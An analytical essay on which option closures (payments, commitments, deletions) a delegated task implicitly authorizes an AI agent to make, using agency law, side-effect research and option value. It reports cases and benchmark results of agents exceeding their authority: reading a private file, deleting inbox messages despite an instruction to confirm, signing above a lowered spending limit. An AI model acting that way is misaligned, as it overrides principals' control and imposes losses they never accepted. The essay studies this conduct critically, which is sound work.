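# Which Option Closures a Delegated Task Implicitly Authorizes

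## What a delegated task uses up and what a reviewer must decide

Delegating a task means letting someone else act for you, and those actions use things up. A person who books a trip for a colleague spends the colleague's money, commits the colleague to one flight, and throws away the notes on hotels that were too expensive. Each of these is an *option closure*, an action that makes something the delegator could have done impossible, harder or more expensive.

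AI agents can send email, make payments and change files, and they now close options for the people who use them. Three roles matter in judging whether they should have. The *principal* is the person or organization the task is for. The *agent* carries the task out. The *reviewer* looks back at the agent's actions once the task is over. "Principal" and "agent" come from the law of agency, which the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarize for US courts and lawyers. In that law, one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. As Kleinberger (2011) notes in a textbook, a computer program cannot be an agent in this legal sense, even when it works as a go-between, so agency law bears on AI agents by analogy. The analogy is useful because lawyers have long dealt with tasks whose instructions left most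 things out.

### Why "close nothing" cannot be the standard

An agent that left every option open could not do anything. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, lists side effects that a model should keep under control. They include buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files and even generating text, which takes some of the user's time and money. By this standard, an agent has side effects even when it only thinks about the task.

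A milder rule would penalize only the closures that nobody can reverse. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains what goes wrong with it. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by collecting numerical rewards, a common safeguard gave the system extra reward for staying able to return to its starting state. If the task requires an irreversible step, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, the system loses that extra reward whatever else it does, so the safeguard gives it no reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire. In tests on small simulated grid worlds, the safeguard failed to prevent side effects when the task itself required something irreversible.

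Their own proposal was to reward the system for keeping *other* tasks achievable, because people will want something else done in the same place later. The method assumes a list of possible future tasks, all equally likely, and no reviewer has such a list for a real office. The reasoning still applies, though. A closure matters because the principal's life or business continues after the task.

The agent also cannot simply ask before each closure. OpenAI calls confirmation of every step impractical and adds that constant requests over trivial matters could train users to approve whatever appears. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, counts 498 cases (7.5 percent) in which an agent acted outside the intended scope of the task, 276 (4.2 percent) in which it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 81 (1.2 percent) in which it asked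 when it should have continued working. Because these are complaints, they are better evidence of what bothers users than of how often agents overstep.

Most tasks carry some permission that nobody spelled out. *Actual authority* is the permission an agent has because it reasonably believes, from what the principal conveyed, that the principal wishes the act. *Implied authority* is the part of it that the principal never stated and that follows from the task, its purpose, custom or past dealings. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of someone who has to drive a package across the country and may buy gasoline on the principal's account, although the principal never mentioned it. The text also considers whether an instruction to repair a car's brakes would cover ordering the parts or opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. The instruction clearly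 covers the parts and not the laboratory, but the closures that are hard to judge fall between those two cases.

### Spending, commitment and discarding

Closures differ in their *recovery cost*, the money, time or effort needed to reopen the option, which is infinite if nothing can reopen it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort the actions of AI agents along similar lines. Reading a file changes nothing, and creating one is exactly reversible because one can delete it. Booking a ticket is "compensable", meaning that one can cancel it for a fee. Deleting unique data without a backup is irreversible. They also prove that once an agent has taken a compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with what the user now wants, better planning cannot avoid the cost. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but it rules out the excuse that a capable enough agent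 can always fix things later.

Recovery cost says how hard a loss is to reverse. It leaves open what was lost, and here spending, commitment and discarding come apart.

*Spending* uses up money, which is replaceable, and a reviewer can compare the amount lost with a budget. If the payment is non-refundable, the recovery cost is roughly the amount spent, and the payment closes the option of buying something else with that money.

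*Commitment* binds the principal's later choices, though it may cost nothing at the time, as when an agent signs an exclusive supply contract. Economists have long treated this as a loss in its own right. In the reasoning of *Investment under Uncertainty*, which *Metis AI* (2026) attributes to Dixit and Pindyck, an irreversible commitment "kills" the option to decide later. A commitment also gives another party a claim, so reopening the option depends on that party's consent or price. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a company lets a procurement agent spend up to 20,000 dollars on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiation, someone at the company notices that the limit should have been 10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the corrected figure. The company's practical recourse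 is now the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period, which the same work suggests, would have made the deal much easier to undo.

*Discarding* destroys information, and it may be impossible to undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring the exact state before an agent acted. A full record of that state must exist, the principal must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. In their file experiments, restoring a saved copy of the whole file recovered the original text but also erased legitimate edits made since.

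Discarding material also makes a reviewer's job harder because the best evidence of what it was worth is often the material itself. Estimates of how hard recovery would be are unreliable even when nothing has been lost. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 software tools on a five-level scale of reversibility, and Sufi then re-rated a sample with an AI system's help. Of 148 new ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were more severe. The re-rating is weak evidence about which set was right, since one co-author did it largely from AI suggestions. But some of the disagreement came from questions any reviewer would face, such as who can perform the recovery and whether an outsider might have noticed the change.

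One action can belong to more than one kind (prepaying for a year of office cleaning both spends and commits), and the kind does not settle whether the agent had authority. Yan (2026) ran a user study around a simulated day of 18 agent actions, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The day was designed to include spending, sending and deleting that the assigned tasks required, and other instances of each that went beyond them. Yan opens with a real case of overreach, in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting and it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. Her instruction was explicit, and a reviewer's work is harder when the principal gave no instruction about deletion at all.

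Waiting also closes options. A seller withdraws an offer, the last seats sell, or the free cancellation period on a booking ends. Krakovna and colleagues do not count what happens under a default course of action, such as doing nothing, as a side effect of the system's behaviour, since the system did not cause it. That makes sense for a machine that should not interfere with events around it, but it fits delegation badly because a principal who delegates a task with a deadline is relying on someone to act in time. An agent that lets an offer lapse while it seeks permission has used up one of the principal's options, and a reviewer has to count that loss alongside the others.

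### Four questions about one action

A reviewer must decide whether the task authorized a closure. An action outside the task's authority is *overreach*, even if it did no harm. A reviewer can mistake three related but easier questions for this one: whether the task succeeded, whether anyone suffered harm, and whether the principal is now legally bound.

Task completion is a poor guide to whether an agent stayed within its authorization. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 test tasks, starting from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Each task had a list of completion criteria and a list of unauthorized actions, and an automated judge checked every run against each list separately. Four models, each at two reasoning levels, attempted the tasks in three software environments, for a total of 6,864 runs. They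 completed 6,327, and 1,209 of those (19.1 percent) included an unauthorized action. Agents can also exceed their authorization without completing the task. In one run, a model only had to find a quarterly target figure in its workspace, but it searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before completing the task.

Harm is also a poor proxy for whether an agent exceeded its authority. Zhang and colleagues ran 91 matched pairs of tasks, in which the forbidden action led directly to a safety or privacy harm in one version but not in the other. Agents took the forbidden action in 17.9 percent of runs with the harm and 20.8 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. A reviewer who looked only for damage would have missed the violations in the versions without the harm. Because the researchers set the limits beforehand, the results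 show that agents cross such limits while doing the job well, but not where the limits lie when nobody has set them.

The legal question concerns a different relationship, the one between the principal and the outside world. A principal can owe a supplier money under a contract that the agent had no permission to sign, if the supplier reasonably believed that the agent could sign and that belief goes back to something the principal said or did. Lawyers call this *apparent authority*. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) distinguishes it from actual authority, which depends on the agent's belief rather than the third party's. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, the relationship can arise even if the principal never gave any actual authority, though never from the agent's conduct alone. An enforceable contract may therefore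 prove nothing about whether the agent should have signed it. The reviewer is asking whether the agent stayed within its actual authority, which is a duty the agent owes to the principal.

### A staff meeting for 40 people

In a hypothetical project that illustrates these distinctions, the principal's whole instruction to an AI agent is "Arrange a one-day staff meeting for 40 people, up to 12,000 dollars." While arranging the meeting, the agent does three things the instruction does not mention.

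- It pays a non-refundable deposit of 900 dollars on a venue.
- It signs a 12-month exclusive contract with a caterer, with a minimum spend of 8,000 dollars. The contract lowers the price of this meeting's meal from 2,400 dollars to 2,160.
- It deletes five rejected drafts of the invitation. No other copies exist.

The principal could have answered a message within two hours, and the venue was holding the date for another two days. The meeting went well.

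Paying the deposit is spending, signing the catering contract is a commitment that saves 240 dollars now, and the deletion is discarding. The reviewer knows that the task succeeded and must decide for each closure whether the authority to arrange the meeting covered it. There are three main ways to decide this.

On the *scope view*, a task authorizes a closure if a reasonable reading of the task includes it. On the *proportionality view*, a task authorizes a closure if it was needed and was not excessive given the task's worth. On the *approval view*, a task authorizes a closure if the principal would have approved it at the time the agent acted.

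Existing guidance for AI systems already combines these ideas. OpenAI tells its models to stay strictly within the scope they have agreed with the user, even when a step outside it seems to be in the user's interest, and to keep each action within that scope proportionate to the objective. Under these rules, a modest and sensible step is still a violation if it falls outside the agreed scope.

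## Reading authority from the task's words, purpose and customs

Agency law has the most developed version of the scope view, because judges have often had to decide what a short instruction covers. Under the central rule, section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (reprinted by Open Casebook), an agent has actual authority for acts that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and for acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on how the agent reasonably understands the principal when deciding how to act. Section 2.01, which defines actual authority generally, also requires the agent's belief to be reasonable at the time of the act.

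Under section 2.02, if the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs, however odd it is. Otherwise, she must read the words as a reasonable person in her position would, given the context, the circumstances of which she has notice and her duty of loyalty to the principal. Her view of the principal's objectives must also fit what the principal conveyed and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances in which the agency began. A reviewer applying this rule needs to know what the principal conveyed and what the agent knew, or had reason to know, when she acted, but not how the purchase turned out.

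Section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's published text requires the agent to stay within her actual authority and to comply with the principal's lawful instructions. It has no exception for acts that turn out well.

*Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) gives a reason to hold an agent to what the principal conveyed, even when the agent can see something better. DeMott, the lead drafter of the third *Restatement*, describes an agent as an extension of the principal. Some other people in positions of trust act as substitutes, deciding what would be best for the person they serve, but an agent's principal stays in charge and can give new instructions during the task. An agent who closes an option because closing it would be good for the principal has therefore made a decision that the principal had kept for herself. This is the best argument for the scope view, since it explains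 why a good bargain can still be a violation.

The scope view also protects the agent. DeMott describes a principal who gives authority as consenting in advance rather than to each transaction, and this consent binds her to transactions within its scope even if she no longer wants to be bound by then. If a principal asks for a venue and changes her mind without telling the agent an hour before the agent books one, the agent has done nothing wrong. If reviewers judged by what principals wanted afterwards, no agent could safely close an option.

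### Necessary, incidental and merely useful acts

Open Casebook treats "necessary or incidental" as one phrase. The difference does not matter for many acts, but it helps to separate the two terms when dealing with closures. An act is *necessary* if the agent cannot do the task without it. It is *incidental* if it is a subordinate act that normally accompanies that kind of task. It is *merely useful* if it would benefit the principal but is neither necessary nor incidental.

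The casebook's brake-repair example also includes a much smaller step than ordering parts, which is turning a half-inch socket counterclockwise. Principals don't give that instruction and don't need to, because undoing the bolts is part of the repair. Ordering parts is also necessary if the old ones have worn out, although it spends the principal's money. Throwing the worn parts away is incidental, since mechanics normally do it but the repair doesn't require it. The laboratory is useful at most, because it might one day produce better brakes for this car.

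Whether a task authorizes an act depends on what the task calls for, not on the act's price or permanence. In another of the casebook's examples, which follows an illustration in the *Restatement*, Adam agrees to auction Paul's hand-painted figurines and so has authority to accept bids. Each accepted bid closes Paul's option to keep that figurine, perhaps permanently, but he asked Adam to sell them. In another edition of Open Casebook, the driver who may buy gasoline to take a package across the country may not buy a gaming system. The gaming system could cost about as much as the fuel, and the driver could probably return it.

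Merely useful acts cause most of the difficulty. An agent can find some benefit to the principal in almost any closure, so if benefit were enough, there would be almost no limit on the agent's authority. The exclusive catering contract in the staff-meeting example saves 240 dollars on lunch, but the agent could have served lunch without it. It is also a mistake to read "necessary" so strictly that hardly anything qualifies. The driver could have paid for the gasoline herself and asked for the money later, and the mechanic could have waited for the principal to buy the brake pads. The word "incidental" covers such cases, where another way existed but no reasonable person would have expected the agent to take it.

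### Working through an instruction

DeMott says an agent must interpret instructions faithfully, in the way the agent reasonably understands the principal would wish at the time. This is close to the approval view, but here the principal's wishes are a guide to what her instruction means. In one of DeMott's examples, the owner of a menagerie tells the person who buys the animals, "Buy no more horses." The buyer must work out whether this forbids replacing a horse that has died, and whether it forbids buying one at a bargain price.

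The words of the instruction come first. "No more horses" can mean no further purchases, which forbids a replacement, or no increase in the number of horses, which allows one. If the buyer knows from experience which the owner means, section 2.02 requires her to follow that meaning. Otherwise, she cannot tell from the grammar whether she may buy a replacement.

The purpose of the instruction helps more. If the stable is full, a replacement leaves the number of horses unchanged, and the owner has no reason to object. If the owner is short of money, or visitors have lost interest in horses, a replacement defeats the point of the instruction. The bargain is harder to defend, because it adds a horse on either reading of the words, and a full stable has no room for it even at a low price. It would fit the instruction only if the owner had stopped buying because horses had become too expensive,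 and the buyer would need some evidence of that. Her duty of loyalty is part of the standard for reading instructions, so she may not choose a reason because it suits the purchase she wants to make, and she needs more support for a convenient reading than the fact that the words allow it.

Custom is part of the context of an instruction. If menageries usually replace dead animals out of a standing budget, a reasonable buyer will assume that practice applies, and an owner who wanted to depart from it would be expected to say so. Rasmusen (2001), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, gives the ordinary commercial case of a department store's general manager, who has implied authority to hire clerks even if nobody ever told him so. For an AI agent that books a venue, the relevant custom comes from venue hire, where deposits are common. The habits of other AI agents would be a poor guide, because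 the principal's expectations come from how people normally book venues.

Past dealings can widen authority, but only for the kind of act they involved. In *Dickerson v. Longoria* (Greene, 2010), Maryland's highest court considered the authority of Carman Dickerson, who had housed and looked after a sick man, Carter Bradley, for about seven years. She deposited his checks and signed his admission papers at hospitals and nursing homes, though he never formally appointed her to act for him in a written power of attorney. The court accepted that his acquiescence had given her authority over his health care and money. The dispute was over an arbitration agreement she had signed, which sent any claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. None of the earlier admission papers in evidence had included such an agreement, so they did not show that he had let her sign one before.

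Dickerson had also told several institutions that she held his power of attorney. The court gave this no weight because an agent cannot expand her own authority by her own acts. The same reasoning applies to the records that AI agents leave. If an agent's log contains the line "user has authorized supplier contracts", a reviewer still has to find something from the user that supports it.

Known limits come last and can override everything before them. Some are explicit, such as a budget, while others arise during the task. Under section 3.10 of the *Restatement*, a principal can revoke authority at any time, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Under section 3.09, authority also ends when new circumstances should lead the agent to reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent, even if the principal has said nothing.

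These rules help with the case of the procurement agent that closed a server deal above the limit its company had just lowered. In agency law, an agent normally has notice of facts it has reason to know. If the lower limit was in a record the agent could have reread before signing, a reviewer has good grounds for calling the deal overreach. If the change wasn't recorded anywhere the agent could have looked, the agent kept its authority and the company made the mistake.

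### Serious closures and general words

A general grant of authority covers less than it appears to when the closure is serious and separate from the task. In Open Casebook's retelling of an illustration from the *Restatement*, Paul hires Adam to buy first editions of gaming books and authorizes him to sign a purchase agreement for them. The seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from junior high school, who adds a clause requiring Paul to arbitrate all his claims over the bullying he suffered there. Adam has no authority to sign that agreement, even if he is Paul's lawyer for tax and estate planning. The casebook takes that variation from a 2018 case in which such a lawyer signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital's admission form.

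Most of the litigation comes from nursing homes. A relative arrives with a patient, and staff hand over a stack of papers that includes an arbitration agreement. Signing it is purely a commitment, since it changes nothing that day but closes the option of taking a later claim to court. After Bradley's death, his estate alleged malpractice, and the nursing home wanted an arbitrator to decide the claim.

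Greene concluded that Dickerson had lacked authority to sign. Her authority covered health care and money, and this decision concerned Bradley's access to a court and a jury. The agreement was a separate document, which stated that the home would provide its services whether or not anyone signed. It also allowed cancellation within fifteen days, so the closure was easy to reverse during that time, but it still fell outside her authority. Ease of reversal makes a closure less worrying, but on the scope view it does not bring an act within the task.

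The court added that its answer would have been different if the home had required a signed arbitration agreement for admission. Signing would then have been part of choosing where Bradley received care, which Dickerson was allowed to do. This makes the agent's authority depend partly on terms that an outsider sets. Greene acknowledged in a footnote that the ruling might appear to encourage care providers to make arbitration compulsory.

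By the same reasoning, an agent ordering lunch for the staff meeting would have authority to sign a 12-month exclusive contract if the caterer refused to sell a single lunch. That gives the agent too much authority if a dozen other caterers sell single lunches. A reviewer should judge whether the contract was necessary for the task, which was to feed 40 people once. Similarly, Paul's enemy put his clause inside the purchase agreement, but that didn't authorize the agent to accept it, because buying a book doesn't require giving up a claim about school bullying.

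Outsiders' terms sometimes bind the principal when they come with a purchase. The American Law Institute describes a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit about homeowners whose roofers had authority to buy and install shingles. The manufacturer had printed its purchase terms, including an arbitration clause, on the packaging, which the roofers opened. The court treated the homeowners as having received notice of the terms through their roofers and accepted them. Accepting the maker's terms is a normal part of buying goods, but arranging someone's care at a nursing home doesn't normally include signing a separate, optional agreement.

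Very broad wording does not necessarily help an agent either. In *Ping v. Beverly Enterprises, Inc.* (Abramson, 2012), Kentucky's highest court considered a power of attorney in which Alma Duncan authorized her daughter to do "any, all, and every act" that was necessary. Duncan had also directed that the document be read liberally and that its list of specific powers not limit the general one. The court nevertheless confined the grant to the property, financial and health matters that the document spelled out, and held that the daughter could not agree to optional arbitration.

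Abramson relied on a rule from the second *Restatement* (1958). Unless the parties agree otherwise, general wording in an authorization covers only acts connected with the business the authority mainly concerns, and a list of particular acts tends to show that the principal did not intend a wider grant. Under this rule, a user who tells an AI agent to "handle everything" for a meeting gives it broad authority over that meeting but none over next year's catering.

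Some rules go further and require the principal to name the serious act. Colorado's court of appeals held in June 2026 that a medical power of attorney gives no authority to agree to arbitration unless it does so expressly, according to Colorado Lawyer's summary, *Reno v. Continuum at Sharmar, Inc* (2026). Section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for US states, likewise requires an express grant before an agent can give away the principal's property or change her beneficiary designations, which settle who receives assets such as life insurance after a death. Closures like these can take away a large part of what someone owns and bring her nothing in return, so a reasonable agent should not infer permission from a general grant.

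In *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Wellner* (2017), the Supreme Court of Kentucky repeated that authority to waive access to the courts is "not to be inferred lightly". But Kentucky had also developed a stricter rule that required a clear statement, and the US Supreme Court rejected it in 2017 because it singled out arbitration agreements for worse treatment. Some of the reluctance in the arbitration cases may therefore come from judges' attachment to jury trials. The cases are good evidence that general words do not cover separate and serious matters, but weaker evidence that every serious act needs its own clause. The rules on gifts and beneficiaries are a better precedent for that requirement.

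### When the principal has to pay anyway

Section 2.03 of the *Restatement* defines apparent authority, the rule that can hold a principal to a contract her agent had no permission to sign. In an example from Rasmusen, a company's home office tells a customer that the sales manager may sell flour without confirmation. The office later withdraws this permission without telling the customer. If the manager then sells flour to that customer, the company must honour the sale because of its earlier message, although the manager has broken the duty in section 8.09. Rasmusen notes that apparent authority can exist even for an act the principal has expressly forbidden.

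Trade custom also matters to third parties who deal with an agent. DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that private restrictions on an agent do not affect a third party when the agent has followed customary industry practice. A supplier who receives an ordinary order from someone who usually places such orders does not have to guess that a memo had lowered the limit the week before, although a reviewer can read that memo.

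Rasmusen starts from the fact that someone must bear the loss when an agent acts without authorization. The agent usually cannot pay, because he has too little money or has disappeared, which leaves the principal and the third party. Rasmusen argues that many agency rules make sense if they place the loss on whichever of these two could have avoided the mistake more cheaply. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, gives both a moral and an economic reason for holding the principal responsible. A principal who chooses to work through an agent receives the benefits of that choice and must bear its foreseeable costs, including unauthorized contracts of a kind that an outsider would be likely to make with someone in the agent's job.

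Both arguments apply readily to AI agents. Software has no money, so nobody can recover a loss from it. The user chose to employ the agent and often set its limits, and a mistaken purchase is among the most foreseeable errors. But a seller may sometimes be able to check an unusual order with less effort or expense than the user would have needed to prevent it, and Rasmusen's approach would then put the loss on the seller.

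Greene noted that anyone who deals with an agent must use reasonable care to find out whether the agent is acting within her powers, and that the nursing home appeared not to have checked. An outsider's claim of reasonable belief is not enough. In New Jersey Courts' *Gayles v. Sky Zone*, another adult signed a trampoline park's waiver for a child, who then broke his leg. The park argued that it had reasonably believed the adult had authority to sign on the parent's behalf. The appeals court held that the record did not entitle the park to win on that ground without a trial of the facts.

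For purchases by AI agents, the practical position appears less favourable to the user. Kiplinger, a personal finance outlet, compares using an AI agent to handing someone a credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank treats the payment as authorized by the cardholder. Kiplinger says American Express is currently the only card provider that protects against incorrect purchases by AI, and it recommends giving the agent a separate account with a small balance. Its account of what banks do relies on one person, Aaron Painter, head of the security firm Nametag, and cites no bank's terms. Users would be wise to check those terms, as Painter advises.

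Even if he is right about the banks, a refused refund is weak evidence of the agent's authority. The bank considers whether the user allowed the agent to pay, while the reviewer needs to know what the user allowed it to buy. A capped account is also weak evidence. If a user puts 500 dollars in an account so that an agent can buy printer ink, the cap limits what she can lose but doesn't authorize the agent to spend 500 dollars on a chair.

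### How much reasonableness can settle

An obvious objection to the scope view is that an instruction's words and purpose leave most closures undecided, so a reviewer who claims to find the answer in them is supplying it himself or herself. The staff-meeting instruction contains nothing about deposits, exclusive contracts or old drafts, and its evident purpose, a good meeting, is compatible with almost anything.

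Defenders of the scope view can reply that under Section 2.02, the reviewer considers what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood, not just the literal meaning of the instructions. That includes what a reasonable person would infer from silence. If a principal does not mention an ordinary step, such as buying gasoline for a long drive, the agent would naturally infer that she expects it, whereas her silence about giving up her right to sue suggests that she never considered it.

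The case law only partly supports this reply. Judges applying the same standard to the same papers do disagree. In Duncan's case, the trial court found no authority, the appeals court found nearly unlimited authority, and the state's highest court agreed with the trial court. Greene reversed a trial judge who had found that Bradley expected Dickerson to act for him. California's appeals courts reached opposite results in nursing-home cases that Greene called difficult to reconcile.

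But the disagreement has narrowed over time. A later California decision, summarized by the law firm Horvitz & Levy, rejected the more permissive view on the ground that an optional agreement cannot be necessary to the agent's job. The Arkansas Court of Appeals (2024) reported that most state courts that have considered the matter hold that authority over health care does not include authority to sign a separate, optional arbitration agreement. It became easier to predict what courts would find reasonable in this area because judges had decided dozens of similar cases. Reviewers of AI agents have no comparable body of decisions, although researchers have begun to test how the agents infer the limits of a task.

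The Arkansas decision also addresses a more specific form of the objection, that almost any closure falls within a task described broadly enough. Signing an exclusive catering contract is not part of arranging a meeting, but it could well be part of "looking after staff events". The nursing home's side had described the relative's role in the admission in more abstract terms, and the court was not persuaded that this changed the result. A reviewer can likewise describe the task at the same level of generality as the principal did. This principal asked for a one-day meeting, so a claim that she really wanted better catering arrangements all year needs evidence from her.

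When the evidence doesn't settle whether an agent had authority, courts decide by the burden of proof. In the Colorado case, the nursing home had to show that the daughter had authority, offered no evidence, and lost. A reviewer who follows this practice will treat a closure as unauthorized unless something in the words, purpose, customs or past dealings supports it. The analogy is imperfect because the nursing home was an outsider trying to enforce a contract, while an agent answers to its own principal. But the approach fits section 8.09, which makes the agent responsible for staying within its authority.

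Agency law is least useful for judging whether an assistant may discard something. Section 2.01 concerns acts that have legal consequences for the principal, and the cases are about contracts, waivers and payments. Deleting five drafts of an invitation normally has no legal consequences. A reviewer can still consider whether a reasonable assistant would have deleted them, but there are few cases to consult and customs vary. Some offices archive every version of a document, while others clear them out each month.

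The size of a commitment raises a further difficulty. Suppose the venue's non-refundable deposit in the staff-meeting example had been $9,000 instead of $900. The instruction and purpose would be the same, paying deposits would still be customary, and the sum would be within the $12,000 budget. Yet most people would doubt that the agent should have paid it without first telling the principal, because the amount at risk seems large compared with what a one-day meeting is worth.

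## Weighing the closure against what the task was worth

On the proportionality view, the doubt about the 9,000-dollar deposit is about whether the agent had the authority to make it. A one-day meeting is of modest value to the person who asks for it, so a reviewer has little reason to think her request authorized the agent to risk most of her budget.

People describe a task by the result they want, and they can't list everything they would refuse to give up for it. An AI agent that works in someone's email and bank accounts can reach years of correspondence, every supplier and all the savings. If silence counted as permission, the smallest errand would put all of that at risk. Nobody delegates a task in order to end up worse off, so the task's worth limits what the agent may give up for it. The principal never has to state this limit, and the agent can usually estimate it. A reviewer who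 reads a small task as permission for a large loss assumes that the principal accepted a trade she had no reason to make.

### Three questions about a closure

Courts in many countries use a proportionality test to decide whether a government was justified in restricting a right. A common version has three steps, which also apply to delegation. A closure passes only if it served the task, no other way of doing the task would have closed less, and the loss was not excessive for what the closure gained.

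Asking whether a closure served the task rules out few closures, since an agent can usually point to some connection. Whether the agent could have done the task while closing fewer options often decides if the closure was authorized. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) gives two examples that show why. In one, an agent has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are equally irreversible, but the agent can walk around the vase if it takes slightly longer, while it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs.

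A reviewer can often judge whether a task justified closing an option without estimating the value of either. When there are two ways to do the same task, she only has to know which leaves the principal with more options. In office work, an agent can often archive a file instead of deleting it, or sign for a month instead of a year. If an agent deletes an old file to free disk space, it is hard to say whether the file was worth more than the space. But the reviewer doesn't need to know that if the agent could have freed the same space by compressing the file.

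Even the way of doing a task that closes off fewer options may be irreversible. In one of the simulated grid worlds that Krakovna and colleagues used, the agent must push a box out of its path. Pushing the box down traps it in a corner for good, while pushing it right takes a slightly longer path but leaves it movable. The agent can't restore the exact starting position either way, so a rule that rewarded it only for staying able to return to the start would give it no reason to prefer pushing right.

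An alternative that closes fewer options can cost more. Suppose a non-refundable ticket costs 250 dollars and a fully refundable one costs 400. The refundable ticket keeps the option to cancel without losing money, but it is the better buy only if the chance of cancelling is above 37.5 percent. An agent that bought the cheaper ticket for a trip that will almost certainly happen did nothing wrong. Passing over the alternative counts against the agent only if the extra cost was reasonable for what it would have kept open.

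When an agent can complete a task only by closing off an option, the reviewer has to ask whether the loss was excessive. On the proportionality view, some tasks should fail because completing them would cause an excessive loss. Suppose a user asks an agent to install a program, but the disk is full and the only thing large enough to remove is the sole copy of a client's photographs. Deleting them would be excessive, so the agent should leave the program uninstalled.

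The gain in this comparison is what the closure added, which may be much less than the value of the whole task. If a second venue would have taken a refundable deposit, a non-refundable deposit of $9,000 on the first bought only the first venue's advantages over the second. An agent that defends the deposit by saying the meeting needed a venue overstates the gain, because the second venue would also have met that need.

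### How large a closure is

Price is the easiest part of a closure to measure, but it can overstate or understate what the principal stands to lose. A non-refundable deposit normally counts towards the bill, so the principal loses it only if she cancels. If the chance of that is one in twenty, the expected loss on a 9,000-dollar deposit is 450 dollars. The average is not all that matters, though, because a small charity might be unable to bear losing the full deposit. A signature costs nothing to give, but it can commit the principal to a larger loss than anything else the agent does that day.

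Considering how fully an action can be undone partly corrects this. *POLAR* (2026), a system for preventing risky actions by AI agents that use software tools, scores this from 0 to 1. Each rule about undoing an action has a weight, *w*. An action with an exact inverse scores the full *w*. If a later action can only compensate for it, the score is *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss depends on the kind of compensation. For example, a booking that can be cancelled for a fee would score 0.8 if the weight were 1 and the loss 0.2. Some actions, such as a booking with free cancellation until Friday, would score the full *w* only while a condition holds, and zero after that. An action that uses something up scores zero from the start.

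One of *POLAR*'s comparison methods prompts an AI model to answer with a single word, "reversible" or "irreversible", and counts anything one can compensate for as reversible. By that standard, a booking with a 90 percent cancellation fee could count as reversible. A reviewer judging whether a loss was excessive needs the scale, because the one-word label doesn't show how large the loss was.

Neither price nor recovery cost includes the value of being able to decide later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, developed a way to measure it. It is now called *quasi-option value*, which OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. The standard example is a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Clearing it is irreversible, the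 value of the standing forest is uncertain, and the owner will know more later.

The same reasoning applies to choosing a supplier. Suppose a contract with vendor A is worth 1,000 to the principal, and she can sign it today or next week. By next week she will know whether vendor B can deliver. A contract with B is worth 2,000 if it can and nothing if it can't. The chance that B can deliver is 0.4, and she can use only one vendor.

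Signing with A today is worth 1,000. Betting on B today is worth 0.4 × 2,000 = 800. If she waits, she takes B when B can deliver and A when it cannot, which is worth

$$0.4 \times 2{,}000 + 0.6 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}400.$$

The quasi-option value is the value of waiting minus the better of the two immediate choices:

$$1{,}400 - \max(1{,}000,\ 800) = 400.$$

An agent that signs with A today therefore costs its principal 400, even though no money leaves her account and A is a good vendor. The mistake is easy to make because A does beat B on average. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) admits that he and generations of other analysts made it by replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages. He also shows that the option value is never negative, because choosing after the outcome is known is at least as good on average as choosing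 before.

The same calculation includes the recovery cost. Suppose the contract with A lets the principal leave for a fee of 100. She would pay it only if B turned out well, so signing today is worth 0.4 × 1,900 + 0.6 × 1,000 = 1,360, and the closure costs her 40. For fees up to 1,000, the closure costs her the fee multiplied by the chance that she pays it. Above that, leaving is never worthwhile and the cost stays at 400. Adding the recovery cost to the option value would count the same loss twice.

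The 400 also depends on A's offer staying open. If A would certainly withdraw it, waiting would be worth only 800 and the agent should sign. Waiting is better if the offer has more than a one-in-three chance of staying open for the week. Waiting also gains the principal nothing if she would learn nothing about B by next week, and the OECD stresses this condition too.

Fisher argues that quasi-option value is formally equivalent to the option value that Dixit and Pindyck use for business investment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if one keeps the option open, while the Dixit-Pindyck measure is the net value of keeping it open when one will learn. For the two vendors, both equal 400. Dixit and Pindyck conclude, in a passage the OECD quotes, that the cost of an investment should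 include the lost option value.

This matters more in some real cases than in others. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. In a survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now rather than learning for another year was more than 75 percent of what people would pay on average, though only 158 people responded. Before concluding that keeping an option open was worth a lot, a reviewer needs some sign that the principal was likely to learn something and might have acted on it.

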